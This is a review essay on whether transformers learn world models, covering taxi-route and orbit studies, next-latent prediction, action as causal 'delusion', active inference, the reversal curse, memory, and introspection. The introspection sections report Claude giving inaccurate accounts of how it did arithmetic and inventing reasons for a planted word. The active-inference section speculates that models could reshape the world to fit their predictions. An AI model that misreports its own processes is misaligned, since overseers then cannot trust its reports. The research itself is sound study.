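*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple game to show that a predictor can do well without tracking the state of the world. Two players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that always gives the seven columns equal probability keeps no record of the board, yet each column it predicts is a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only when its column is full.

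Vafa and colleagues looked for the same problem in transformers trained on taxi journeys through Manhattan. Each journey listed a starting point, a destination and a sequence of compass directions, and the transformers learned to predict the next direction. Some learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with random changes to street lengths, and some from random walks. Almost every turn the transformers ranked first was legal.

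Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks had learned a street map by checking whether they treated two routes to the same corner, with the same destination, as allowing the same continuations. A network that always does so has a *compression score* of 1. The network trained on random walks scored 0.50 and the others 0.10 or less. The street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-walk network's journeys contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. Detours also caused failures. A network trained on shortest routes completed 99% of journeys legally, but only 69% when random legal turns replaced 1% of its choices, and under 10% when they replaced 10%.

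Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the same networks and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks. They could identify the taxi's current corner almost perfectly from that network's activity. When they replaced the code for one corner with the code for another, the network chose the right move for the new corner in 93% of cases, compared with 8% when they inserted the code for a random corner. Another part of the activity encoded the direction of the destination. Removing that part left the moves legal but severely reduced the network's ability to reach distant destinations.

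| Training journeys | Legal next turns | Compression score | Corners decoded with at least 90% accuracy | Next corner recovered from position and move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | about 100% | 0.10 | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Shortest routes, altered street lengths | about 100% | 0.05 | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 99.6% | 89.2% |

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the random-walk network's errors to losing track of its position, although its map is good. The network stores more than 4,500 corners as overlapping patterns, mostly within 244 dimensions. On journeys much longer than those in training, the signal for the true corner weakens, and the signal for a wrong one can exceed it. Corners with the same legal turns have similar patterns, so the network often still makes a legal turn when it confuses two corners. Strengthening the correct signal at every move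 raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of legal journeys from 91.5% to 97.3%.

This is convincing for the random-walk network, although a score of 0.69 leaves a good deal unexplained. It also shows that testing outputs alone can miss a world model. But the networks trained on shortest routes did lack a usable map, even though their next turns were legal just as often. What the networks learned depended on which journeys they saw in training. Someone who always takes the best route visits few of the places where a mistake would reveal ignorance of the streets. Much human writing may resemble the shortest routes in this respect, since people rarely write down their false starts.

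### Orbits

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts planetary motion has learned the law of gravity. The transformer was trained on simulated solar systems and predicted orbits accurately, even in systems it had not seen. Vafa and colleagues then trained it briefly on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet. If its internal states already tracked positions and masses as Newton's laws require, it should have generalized correctly from these examples, but it predicted the forces poorly. When Vafa and colleagues looked for a formula that fitted the predicted forces, they found a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

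The test is good because it measures how a model extends limited information to new cases, which is much of what a world model is for. But it does not show that prediction always produces such fragments. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded the positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each axis into 7,000 segments and made each one a separate token, so at the start of training the network had no information about which segments were neighbours. After training on 20 billion tokens, the internal codes still reflected the true positions only roughly (R² = 0.86), and an orbit that was circular in space became four fuzzy clouds. The network therefore could not calculate distances accurately, which it would need to do to calculate a force that depends on distance.

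Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise to the earlier positions in training, so that small errors would not accumulate. What the network learned then depended on how far back it could look. With a long context, it fitted an ellipse to the earlier positions and continued the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did. With a context restricted to the immediate past, it developed an internal representation of the gravitational force. Newton's laws need only the last two positions. If r is the planet's position relative to the sun, Δt the time between observations and GM the strength of the sun's gravity, then to a good approximation

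r(t + Δt) = 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t) (Δt)² / |r(t)|³

An ellipse fitted to a planet's past positions and a force law can both predict an undisturbed orbit. If something struck the planet, the old ellipse would be useless, but the force law would still apply once two new positions were available. A system that learns to predict undisturbed orbits could therefore learn either model, and the form of its input and the length of its memory can determine which. Brains and transformers differ in both. Neighbouring points in a scene fall on neighbouring points of the retina, and people can't consult an exact record of the last thousand things they saw.

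### Predicting latents instead of tokens

Some neuroscientists propose joint-embedding models of cortex, which predict an internal representation, or *latent*, of the next input. Two papers from 2026 support different answers on whether predicting latents gives a system a better world model than predicting tokens, because the papers use different tests.

In *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) considered how much data each method needs. Their artificial language builds a sentence from a tree of hidden symbols L levels deep. Each symbol can expand in m equally likely ways into a group of symbols on the level below, with the visible tokens at the bottom. Groups that come from the same hidden symbol are synonyms. A learner can recognise them because they appear in the same contexts, much as one could guess that "wee" and "little" are related.

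A hidden symbol high in the tree is only weakly related to any one token. Every expansion between them that the learner has not yet worked out multiplies the number of examples it needs by m. With v possible symbols on each level, a learner that predicts tokens needs on the order of v × m^(L+1) sentences to recover the hidden symbols below the top of the tree. A learner that predicts latents first groups the synonyms on the lowest level, then treats these groups as tokens and repeats the process. The distance to the target stays the same on every level, so v × m³ sentences are enough, apart from logarithmic factors. With eight symbols (v = 8), four expansions (m = 4) and five levels (L = 5), this is about 500 sentences instead of about 33,000, leaving out the constants.

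Korchinski and colleagues confirmed the scaling with a clustering algorithm and with neural networks. They suggest it may explain why language models need over 100,000 times as much language as a child. The artificial grammar is easier to learn than English, because its tree always has the same shape and no group of symbols is ambiguous. Both learners eventually recover the same tree. On this account, predicting latents changes how soon a system finds the hidden causes, which matters a great deal when data are limited.

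Wang, Cai and Hong (2026), in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, define a world model as a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state and can be applied repeatedly to its own output to imagine possible futures. A network trained to minimise squared error on the next latent learns only the average next state, as with the ball that might go left or right. Suppose the next state is the square of the current one plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Starting from 0, the average next state is 0, and applying the learned rule to that average gives 0 again. The true average after two steps is 1, because the second step squares the noise from the first, and the average of that square is 1.

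In the simplest experiment, each value was 0.9 times the last plus noise. The network learned this rule almost exactly, yet its error was 0.998 one step ahead and 5.10 after 16 steps. The error grew because the noise is unpredictable, not because the forecast was flawed. The result shows only that a low one-step loss is a poor guide to how uncertain the distant future is. In another experiment, the network received one coordinate of a rotating point. Its error after 16 steps was 0.778 when it had only the current value and 0.056 when it had the last eight, because the direction of motion can be recovered from past values.

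The criticism applies much more to squared-error models of cortex than to language models, which predict a whole distribution. By the chain rule, a model that predicts the next token accurately and samples from its own predictions produces whole texts with the right probabilities. Wang and colleagues worked with small artificial processes, and they accept that in the simplest of these, the one-step average and the size of the noise together determine every later step. Their result is also compatible with that of Korchinski and colleagues, because predicting latents can be an efficient way to discover the hidden states, while a system that imagines futures must also represent how those futures vary.

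### Seeing and doing

None of these predictors has to choose an action and then experience its consequences. Suppose there are many forks in the hills. At each fork, one path leads to a village, and that path is equally likely to be the left or the right. Local people usually know the way and take the correct path 95% of the time. A walker passes a house in the first kilometre 80% of the time on the correct path and 20% of the time on the wrong one. A language model trains on records of these walks, which mention the turns and the houses but not what the walker knew.

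If a record says that someone went left and passed no house, the probability that left was correct is

(0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) ≈ 0.83

The missing house is evidence against the left path, but a walker who probably knew the way chose it, which is stronger evidence in its favor.

Now the model has to guide a stranger, who has no idea which path is correct. It generates the next token as usual and picks "left" with probability 1/2. The stranger goes left and passes no house. This choice was effectively a coin toss, so it contains no information about the paths, and the right figure is

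(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

The stranger should turn back. But the model's context contains the word "left" just as a local's record would, so the model continues as though the path had a 0.83 probability of being correct.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "delusion" for this error, in which a sequence model treats its own action as evidence about the task. A perfect Bayesian predictor of the written records would make the same error, so lowering the loss on those records would not fix it. The error comes from a *confounder*, the walker's knowledge, which influences both the choice of path and what the walker sees but does not appear in the text. If the records included the locals' reasons, there would be no confounder and no delusion. Ortega and colleagues accept that the problem may have little effect on many practical tasks.

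Their solution is to treat an action as an *intervention*, meaning that the system caused it, so it gives no evidence about the hidden state until its effects appear. The model should therefore learn to predict observations by training on what actually followed its actions, and learn to choose actions by training on what an expert says they would have done at each point. In the example, a local would accompany the stranger and name the correct path at every fork, even after the stranger had taken the wrong one.

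Animals have some protection against this confusion. A brain region that issues a movement command also sends copies of it to other regions, as Helmholtz supposed for the eye muscles. Rao and colleagues cite recordings showing that activity in nearly the whole mouse cortex reflects an upcoming movement, including in areas that researchers had labelled sensory. In their *active predictive coding* model, each cortical area has one network that predicts the next state from the current state and the action, and another that chooses the action. The area can therefore learn what happens after a left turn separately from who tends to turn left.

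### Language models as active inference agents

The theory of active inference treats action as part of prediction. Kulveit and colleagues use it to compare language models with active inference agents, and find a large overlap. Both have a generative model that can simulate their inputs, and both improve it by reducing prediction error. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that language models are not wholly passive. People publish a model's text, carry out its plans and pick up its ideas, so its output changes the world, including the text from which later models learn.

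Kulveit and colleagues think the main difference is that a language model's loop from action back to perception is weak and slow. An animal sees at once what its movement did. In 2023, developers trained a new generation of a language model only about once a year, and this training mostly did not draw on what the previous generation had done in use. Within a conversation, a model's own words enter its context in the same way as anyone else's. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people can't tell their own actions from outside influences.

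Giovanni Pezzulo, Karl Friston and colleagues argue, as Kulveit and colleagues describe their view, that living things acquire their generative models through purposeful interaction with their surroundings, which gives them a core understanding, and a sense that things matter, on which later knowledge builds. A language model acquires its generative model from text and needs nothing from the world it describes. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the distinction is less fundamental than it seems and may mostly disappear as the loop between a model's output and its training tightens. They expect developers to tighten it for commercial reasons, by training on a model's published output, then on its conversations with users, and eventually by updating the model continuously.

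Kulveit and colleagues also predict that a closed loop would lead models to change the world to fit their predictions. Ordinary next-token training gives only weak grounds for expecting this. The text is fixed before training starts, so each training step can improve the forecast but can't reward an earlier output for having made the text easier to predict. They recognise that an effect across generations of models would require the new model to be sufficiently similar to the one whose output it learned from.

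Tool-using agents have since changed part of the comparison. These language models can run programs, search the web or operate other software, and they read the results before continuing. Developers train many of them using reinforcement learning that rewards completing a task.

| | Animal, according to active inference | Language model in 2023 | Tool-using agent trained by reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
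| Main source of its world model | Its own interactions | Other people's text | Other people's text, then the results of its own actions |
| Observes the effects of its actions | Continuously | Rarely | After each tool call |
| Separates its actions from its input | Copies of motor commands | No | Partly, with special tokens |
| Updates its model during use | Yes | Only in context | Usually only in context |

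At the fork, an agent that took its own choice as evidence would reach the village less often and receive less reward. Reinforcement learning should therefore weaken this habit, at least in tasks like those the agent practised. This is a step towards learning from interventions, so it is out of date to describe language models as passive predictors.

Rao and colleagues (December 2025) call tool calls and rewarded tokens "pseudo-actions". They object that the same network produces both the actions and the predictions, and that rewards pull it away from the data it learned to predict. In their example, a shopping agent can write that an avocado is soft but has never pressed one. The objection about touch is weaker for an agent that works only with software, because it can interact fully with what it needs to understand by running a program and reading the error message.

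The objection about the training objective is more serious. Reinforcement learning usually changes the probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote, according to the reward that followed. It doesn't by itself train the agent to predict what a tool will return. In active inference, the error between expected and actual consequences drives both learning and action. A language-model agent could therefore learn which command tends to succeed without learning what the command does, much as the taxi networks learned the shortest routes without learning how the streets connect. To test for this, one could ask an agent for the probabilities of the possible results before each tool call, and check whether training on the task lowers the log loss of those forecasts as well as raising the success rate.

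## Where knowledge is stored and what can be put into words

An agent that has learned what its commands do may still answer a question about them wrongly. The question may require it to recall the fact in an unfamiliar direction, or the information may guide its predictions without being available for it to report. Both happen in people and in language models.

### One new fact in a brain and in a language model

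Suppose someone says at dinner that Daphne Barrington directed the film *A Journey Through Time*. (Researchers made up both for an experiment.) A listener keeps the sentence in working memory, which holds only a few items and loses them within seconds. For the listener to remember the fact after the conversation, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, has to link the name, the film and the dinner after a single exposure. A week later, the film's title can bring back the whole episode. The cortex changes only a little at first, but the hippocampus reactivates the episode over the following weeks, partly during sleep, and each reactivation changes the cortex a little more. Eventually the listener may remember who directed the film but not who said so.

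James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed this account, the theory of *complementary learning systems*, in 1995. They argued that a brain needs two systems because a single network that learns quickly damages what it has already learned. In one of their simulations, a network that had learned about various animals and plants was then trained only on facts about penguins, which are birds but swim and cannot fly. It learned these facts quickly but lost some of its knowledge of other animals. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old examples, the network learned more slowly but kept that knowledge. On their account, the hippocampus stores the new facts at once and replays them among older memories.

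The cortex can apparently also learn fast when a new fact fits what the animal already knows. In 2007, Dorothy Tse and colleagues found that rats that already knew where several flavours of food were buried could learn the places of new flavours in one trial. The rats still remembered these places after the researchers destroyed the hippocampus two days later.

A language model can receive the sentence about Barrington in its context or in its training text. If the sentence is in the context, the model can access its exact wording, but only during that conversation. Training on it changes the weights slightly to make the sentence more probable, and the network keeps no separate copy.

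| What the store does | Brain | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the current conversation | Working memory: a few items, for seconds | Context: every token, until the conversation ends or outgrows it |
| Keeps single events for later | Hippocampus, after one exposure | Nothing built in, though software can save text and put it back into the context |
| Holds general knowledge | Cortex, which mostly learns gradually | Weights, which usually stay fixed after training |

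Rao and colleagues count episodic memory, or memory for single events, among the main things current language models lack. The comparison between context and working memory is also loose. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) cite several researchers who compare attention to episodic memory instead.

### Asking the question backwards

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested what a model can do with a sentence like the one about Barrington after training on it. They fine-tuned language models on invented celebrities paired at random with invented descriptions, so that earlier training could not help. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. Given one of these descriptions, a model assigned the right name no higher probability than random words, according to the summary in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).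 The effect was milder for facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

A fair test has to reverse the relation as well as the words. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping only the names may produce a claim that does not follow. If Ann is Tom's mother, the correct reversal is that Tom is Ann's child. A model that concluded that Tom is Ann's mother would be overgeneralising.

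The training loss helps to explain the failure. By the chain rule, the loss on a sentence that begins with the name is

−log p(name) − log p(description | name)

When a sentence names a person and then describes them as the director of a film, training on it makes the name more likely to begin a sentence and the description more likely to follow the name. It doesn't directly train p(name | description), the probability used to answer a question that gives the description and asks for the name. That probability can change only as a side effect, because the network uses the same weights for both predictions. A Bayesian reader would instead update a belief about who directed the film, and could use that belief to answer questions in either direction.

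This is consistent with the proof that the Bayesian predictor has the lowest expected loss. Some new texts will mention the film before its director, and a network that had learned the fact in both directions would predict them better. Gradient descent on a limited amount of text fails to find this improvement.

People also find some things harder in reverse, such as reciting the alphabet. But Michael Kahana reported in 2002 that when people study pairs of unrelated words, they recall the first word from the second about as well as the second from the first. People therefore differ from language models most on single associations and less on long sequences.

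Besides the direction in which a fact is stated, the variety of its wording in training also affects whether a model can retrieve it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people, fine-tuned them on questions about some of these people, and then asked about the others. With one biography per person, the models answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, which gave the same facts in different words and with the sentences shuffled, they answered more than 96.6% correctly. In a single fixed biography, a network can predict someone's employer from all the preceding details together, so it need not link the employer to the name. When the wording varies, the name is the only reliable clue to the employer.

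Mixing questions and answers into the training from the start raised accuracy above 85%, even when each person had only one biography. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test, because the network first learns from the questions.

### The same text in context and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts about the invented celebrities either in its context or through fine-tuning, using 3,600 training sentences. The model had to match a description to one of four names, and they scored each name by the probability the model assigned to it. Without any training on the sentences, the model performed near chance. It was nearly always right with the whole data set in its context, and almost always wrong after fine-tuning.

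A score near zero is worse than guessing, so a failure to learn the reversed fact cannot fully explain it. The training set also included other celebrities, whose names sometimes came after their descriptions. The fine-tuned model always chose names that it had learned to produce after descriptions, and this learned pattern outweighed whatever it had learned about the right name.

The advantage of context was smaller in other tests. One used a hundred comparisons between nonsense creatures, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Another disguised a real hierarchy of 110 categories in nonsense words and described it in 2,200 short articles. In this second test, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, probably because the model could infer them from related facts. A model that has read "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can connect eagles with birds without reversing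 the first sentence. This resembles the rats that learned faster when new places fitted a familiar layout. When the articles gave only a category's parent category, having the text in context hardly helped.

Lampinen and colleagues then put the training text in a model's context, had the model write out reversals and other inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model's accuracy rose sharply and often exceeded its accuracy with the original text in context. The procedure partly resembles hippocampal replay, in which a fast system supplies training examples for a slow one, but here the examples also contain new conclusions.

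### Objective, data and memory

Changing the training objective can reduce the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, a next-token predictor, with GLM, which learns by filling in missing stretches of text. On one reversal task, GLM got about 80% right and Llama got none. Because the models also differ in other ways, a better comparison is between Llama with and without a modified fine-tuning method, which raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

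Changing the training data while keeping the ordinary objective also works. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained the usual way with the same computing power. They think the problem persists in models trained on trillions of tokens because of *Zipf's law*. A few facts occur extremely often and most occur rarely, so many facts appear in only one order even across the whole internet.

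Neither remedy seems to give a model the Bayesian reader's single belief. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, used four sets of reversal tasks to test training objectives that use text on both sides of a gap. Models succeeded only when training required them to predict the name itself. When the researchers examined the networks' internal activity, the forward and backward versions appeared to be stored as two separate facts.

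Language models' lack of a store for single events may matter as well. In the 1930s, the psychologist Edward Tolman and others studied latent learning in rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but went straight to the right place when they later needed one or the other. *Latent learning* argues that language models mostly fail at this, because training stores what helps with the current task. A model trained to answer "Who did Plato teach?" may not be able to answer "Who taught Aristotle?", although it could easily do so with the training example in its prompt.

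Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues therefore gave networks a memory of earlier training examples. Retrieving a relevant example into the context improved performance on reversals and on finding new goals in a maze. The networks learned to use retrieved text only if some of their training examples already required them to use information from earlier in the same example. The experimenters made sure that the memory retrieved a relevant example, so the result is an upper limit on how much such a memory could help. The hippocampus has to find the relevant memory itself, sometimes from a slight clue, as when a film's title reminds someone of a dinner. Its role in animals is also less certain than the comparison suggests, because damage to it impairs some forms of latent learning and spares others.

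### How much of this persists in newer models

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured storage and recall separately in 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to just before the answer and asked it to finish the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article, two in the fact's original direction and two in reverse.

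The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this measure, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts. Obscure facts were harder to recall even when the models had stored them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most popular fifth of pages and could recall 84.6% of those stored facts. For the least popular fifth, it had stored 94.5% of the facts and could recall 63.3% of those.

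Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the scoring. A model counts as having stored a fact if it passes either storage test, but as knowing the fact only if it passes all four recall questions. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six, it would appear to have stored 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but to know only 66% (0.9⁴), even though all six were equally hard. In practice, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the distortion is smaller. The scoring also can't explain why the gap is so much larger for obscure facts.

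The reversal curse persists in a weaker form. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. With reasoning, the difference shrank from nine percentage points to two. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than the originals, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. But a model could also answer the reversed multiple-choice questions using only the forward association, by starting from each name in the options, such as "Daphne Barrington", and checking which one leads to the film. Reasoning could help in the same way, by suggesting names and checking each of them.

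In 2025, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues measured a language model's knowledge by how often right answers ranked above wrong ones. They ranked the answers in two ways, using the model's output probabilities and using a small classifier trained on its internal activity. In three open models, the measure based on internal activity was 40% higher on average. For some questions, the classifier ranked every right answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts. Calderon and colleagues think a more helpful context might bring out some of this hidden knowledge.

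### Learning and explaining as separate abilities

People can learn to predict without remembering how they learned. In 1996, Barbara Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Larry Squire showed people one to three cards from a set of four and asked them to predict rain or sunshine. Each card predicted the weather only with some probability, so no rule was always right. Over the first 50 trials, patients with amnesia improved about as much as healthy people, but they did poorly on questions about the training session. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which impairs the basal ganglia, remembered the session well but did not learn the task in those trials.

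Together, the two patterns suggest separate systems for habits and for memories of events, but they are weaker evidence that healthy people learn the task unconsciously. In 2006, David Lagnado and colleagues asked healthy participants about the cards during training and found that they had fairly accurate insight into the probabilities and into how they were using the cards.

Language models can sometimes state what they learned from scattered examples. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on the results of individual coin tosses, and the models could then say whether the coin was biased, with no tosses in the context. When the training text gave only the distances between an unnamed city and other cities, a model could identify the city as Paris. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of an unknown function could sometimes write down its definition and calculate its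 inverse, so a model trained in one direction can sometimes work in the other. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated patterns. *Latent learning* also reports that absolute performance on this kind of *out-of-context inference* is usually low.

People find it harder to explain their own decisions than to state a pattern in the world. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly all rejected the idea when the researchers suggested it. Outsiders who only read about such experiments gave much the same explanations as the participants, so Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour with common theories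 about cause and effect.

Claude has made a similar mistake about how it does arithmetic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one, which is what Alexander says a human adult does. A simple explanation is that a model learns to add by predicting answers and learns to explain addition by predicting what people write about it. Nothing in next-token training requires the explanation to match the method.

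Further training can improve such explanations. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o to give particular weights to different attributes when making choices, then asked the models what weights they used. The stated weights correlated with the actual weights at 0.54 and 0.50, and the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 after training on accurate explanations. Even the lower correlations are hard to attribute to common theories, since the researchers had chosen the weights. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which a model has privileged access to its own mechanisms only if it can learn to describe them better than an outsider can. This standard would also suit Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers.

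### Planting a thought

Researchers can directly check a model's report of its internal activity if they put the reported content there themselves. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activity just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then added the resulting pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it could detect an injected thought.

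Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time when the injection was made at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. It reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own words. The injections also did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

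In another experiment, Lindsey made Claude say an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to. Claude usually called it an accident. But when he added the pattern for "bread" to Claude's activity before the word appeared, Claude was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it made up a reason for having thought of it. Claude's judgement about its intention therefore depended on its earlier internal state, but the reason it gave was as unreliable as the shoppers' explanations.

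Noticing the disturbance and naming the concept may be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the detection test extensively in large open models. The models often detected the disturbance without reliably identifying the concept, and their wrong answers tended to be common, concrete words. This suggests a mechanism that responds to unusual activity in general. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes did more than that, naming the concept 20% of the time, but it failed to report or misidentified most injections.

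The ability seems to come from later training. None of the base models Lindsey tested could tell injections from ordinary trials. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found no such ability in open base models and traced its appearance to preference optimisation. It was strongest when a model was playing its usual assistant character. This type of training damaged calibration in the tests by Nakkiran and colleagues, but it can apparently also make a model better at noticing its own internal states.

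### A workspace for words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal activity that a model can put into words. They started from *global workspace theory*, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain run separately and outside awareness, and that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. They take no position on whether language models have experiences.

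The Jacobian lens measures how a small change in each layer's internal activity would affect the score of every token in the vocabulary, now or later in the text, averaged over a thousand prompts. It is named after the matrix of these effects, which gives each token a direction in the network's activity. Pushing the activity in the direction for "rugby" makes the model more likely to say "rugby" at some point. The *J-space* is the set of points that a few such directions can reach. Typically about 25 directions are active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in activity.

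When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the direction for "soccer" was active just before it answered "Soccer". Replacing it with the direction for "rugby" changed the answer to "Rugby". This is not very surprising, because they had defined the directions by their effect on words. In a better test, they split each concept's full pattern of activity into the part inside the J-space, which made up about 6% or 7% of its variation, and the remainder. Swapping the part inside the J-space put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

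The same directions also affect reasoning that a model doesn't write out. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to represent "spider" without writing the word. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. In 50 questions of this kind, similar swaps produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

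Line breaks, one of Alexander's examples, show how what a model uses to predict can differ from what it can report. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it ended its line in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65, but the same replacement did not move the line break when the model was only continuing the text. The pattern held across 11 passages. The network evidently uses the count to predict the next token without making it available to report until a question requires it.

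The lens can find only concepts that have a one-token name, and it shows them as an unordered list, so finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how they are related. Some readings make no sense to the researchers, and a failed swap may mean only that the model represents the concept in some other way. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a response by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. The report was still changing while they commented on it, partly because of their questions, so their response is not an independent replication.

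Gurnee and colleagues found the workspace in a base model too, so next-token training is enough to produce it. Later training changes what enters it. When a user mentions a recent death while asking for practical advice, words such as "sorry" and "grief" become active in the tuned model while it is still processing the message, but in the base model they mostly become active only when it begins to reply. Next-token training thus seems to provide the format for reports, while later training seems to add the assistant's point of view and the ability to detect planted thoughts.

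In the brain, loops between regions can sustain a thought for as long as someone attends to it. A transformer instead passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token, so to reason for longer it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Its writing is then part of the reasoning as well as a report of it. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active J-space directions, Sonnet 4.5's ability to solve school mathematics problems fell much less if it wrote out the steps than if it had to answer at once.
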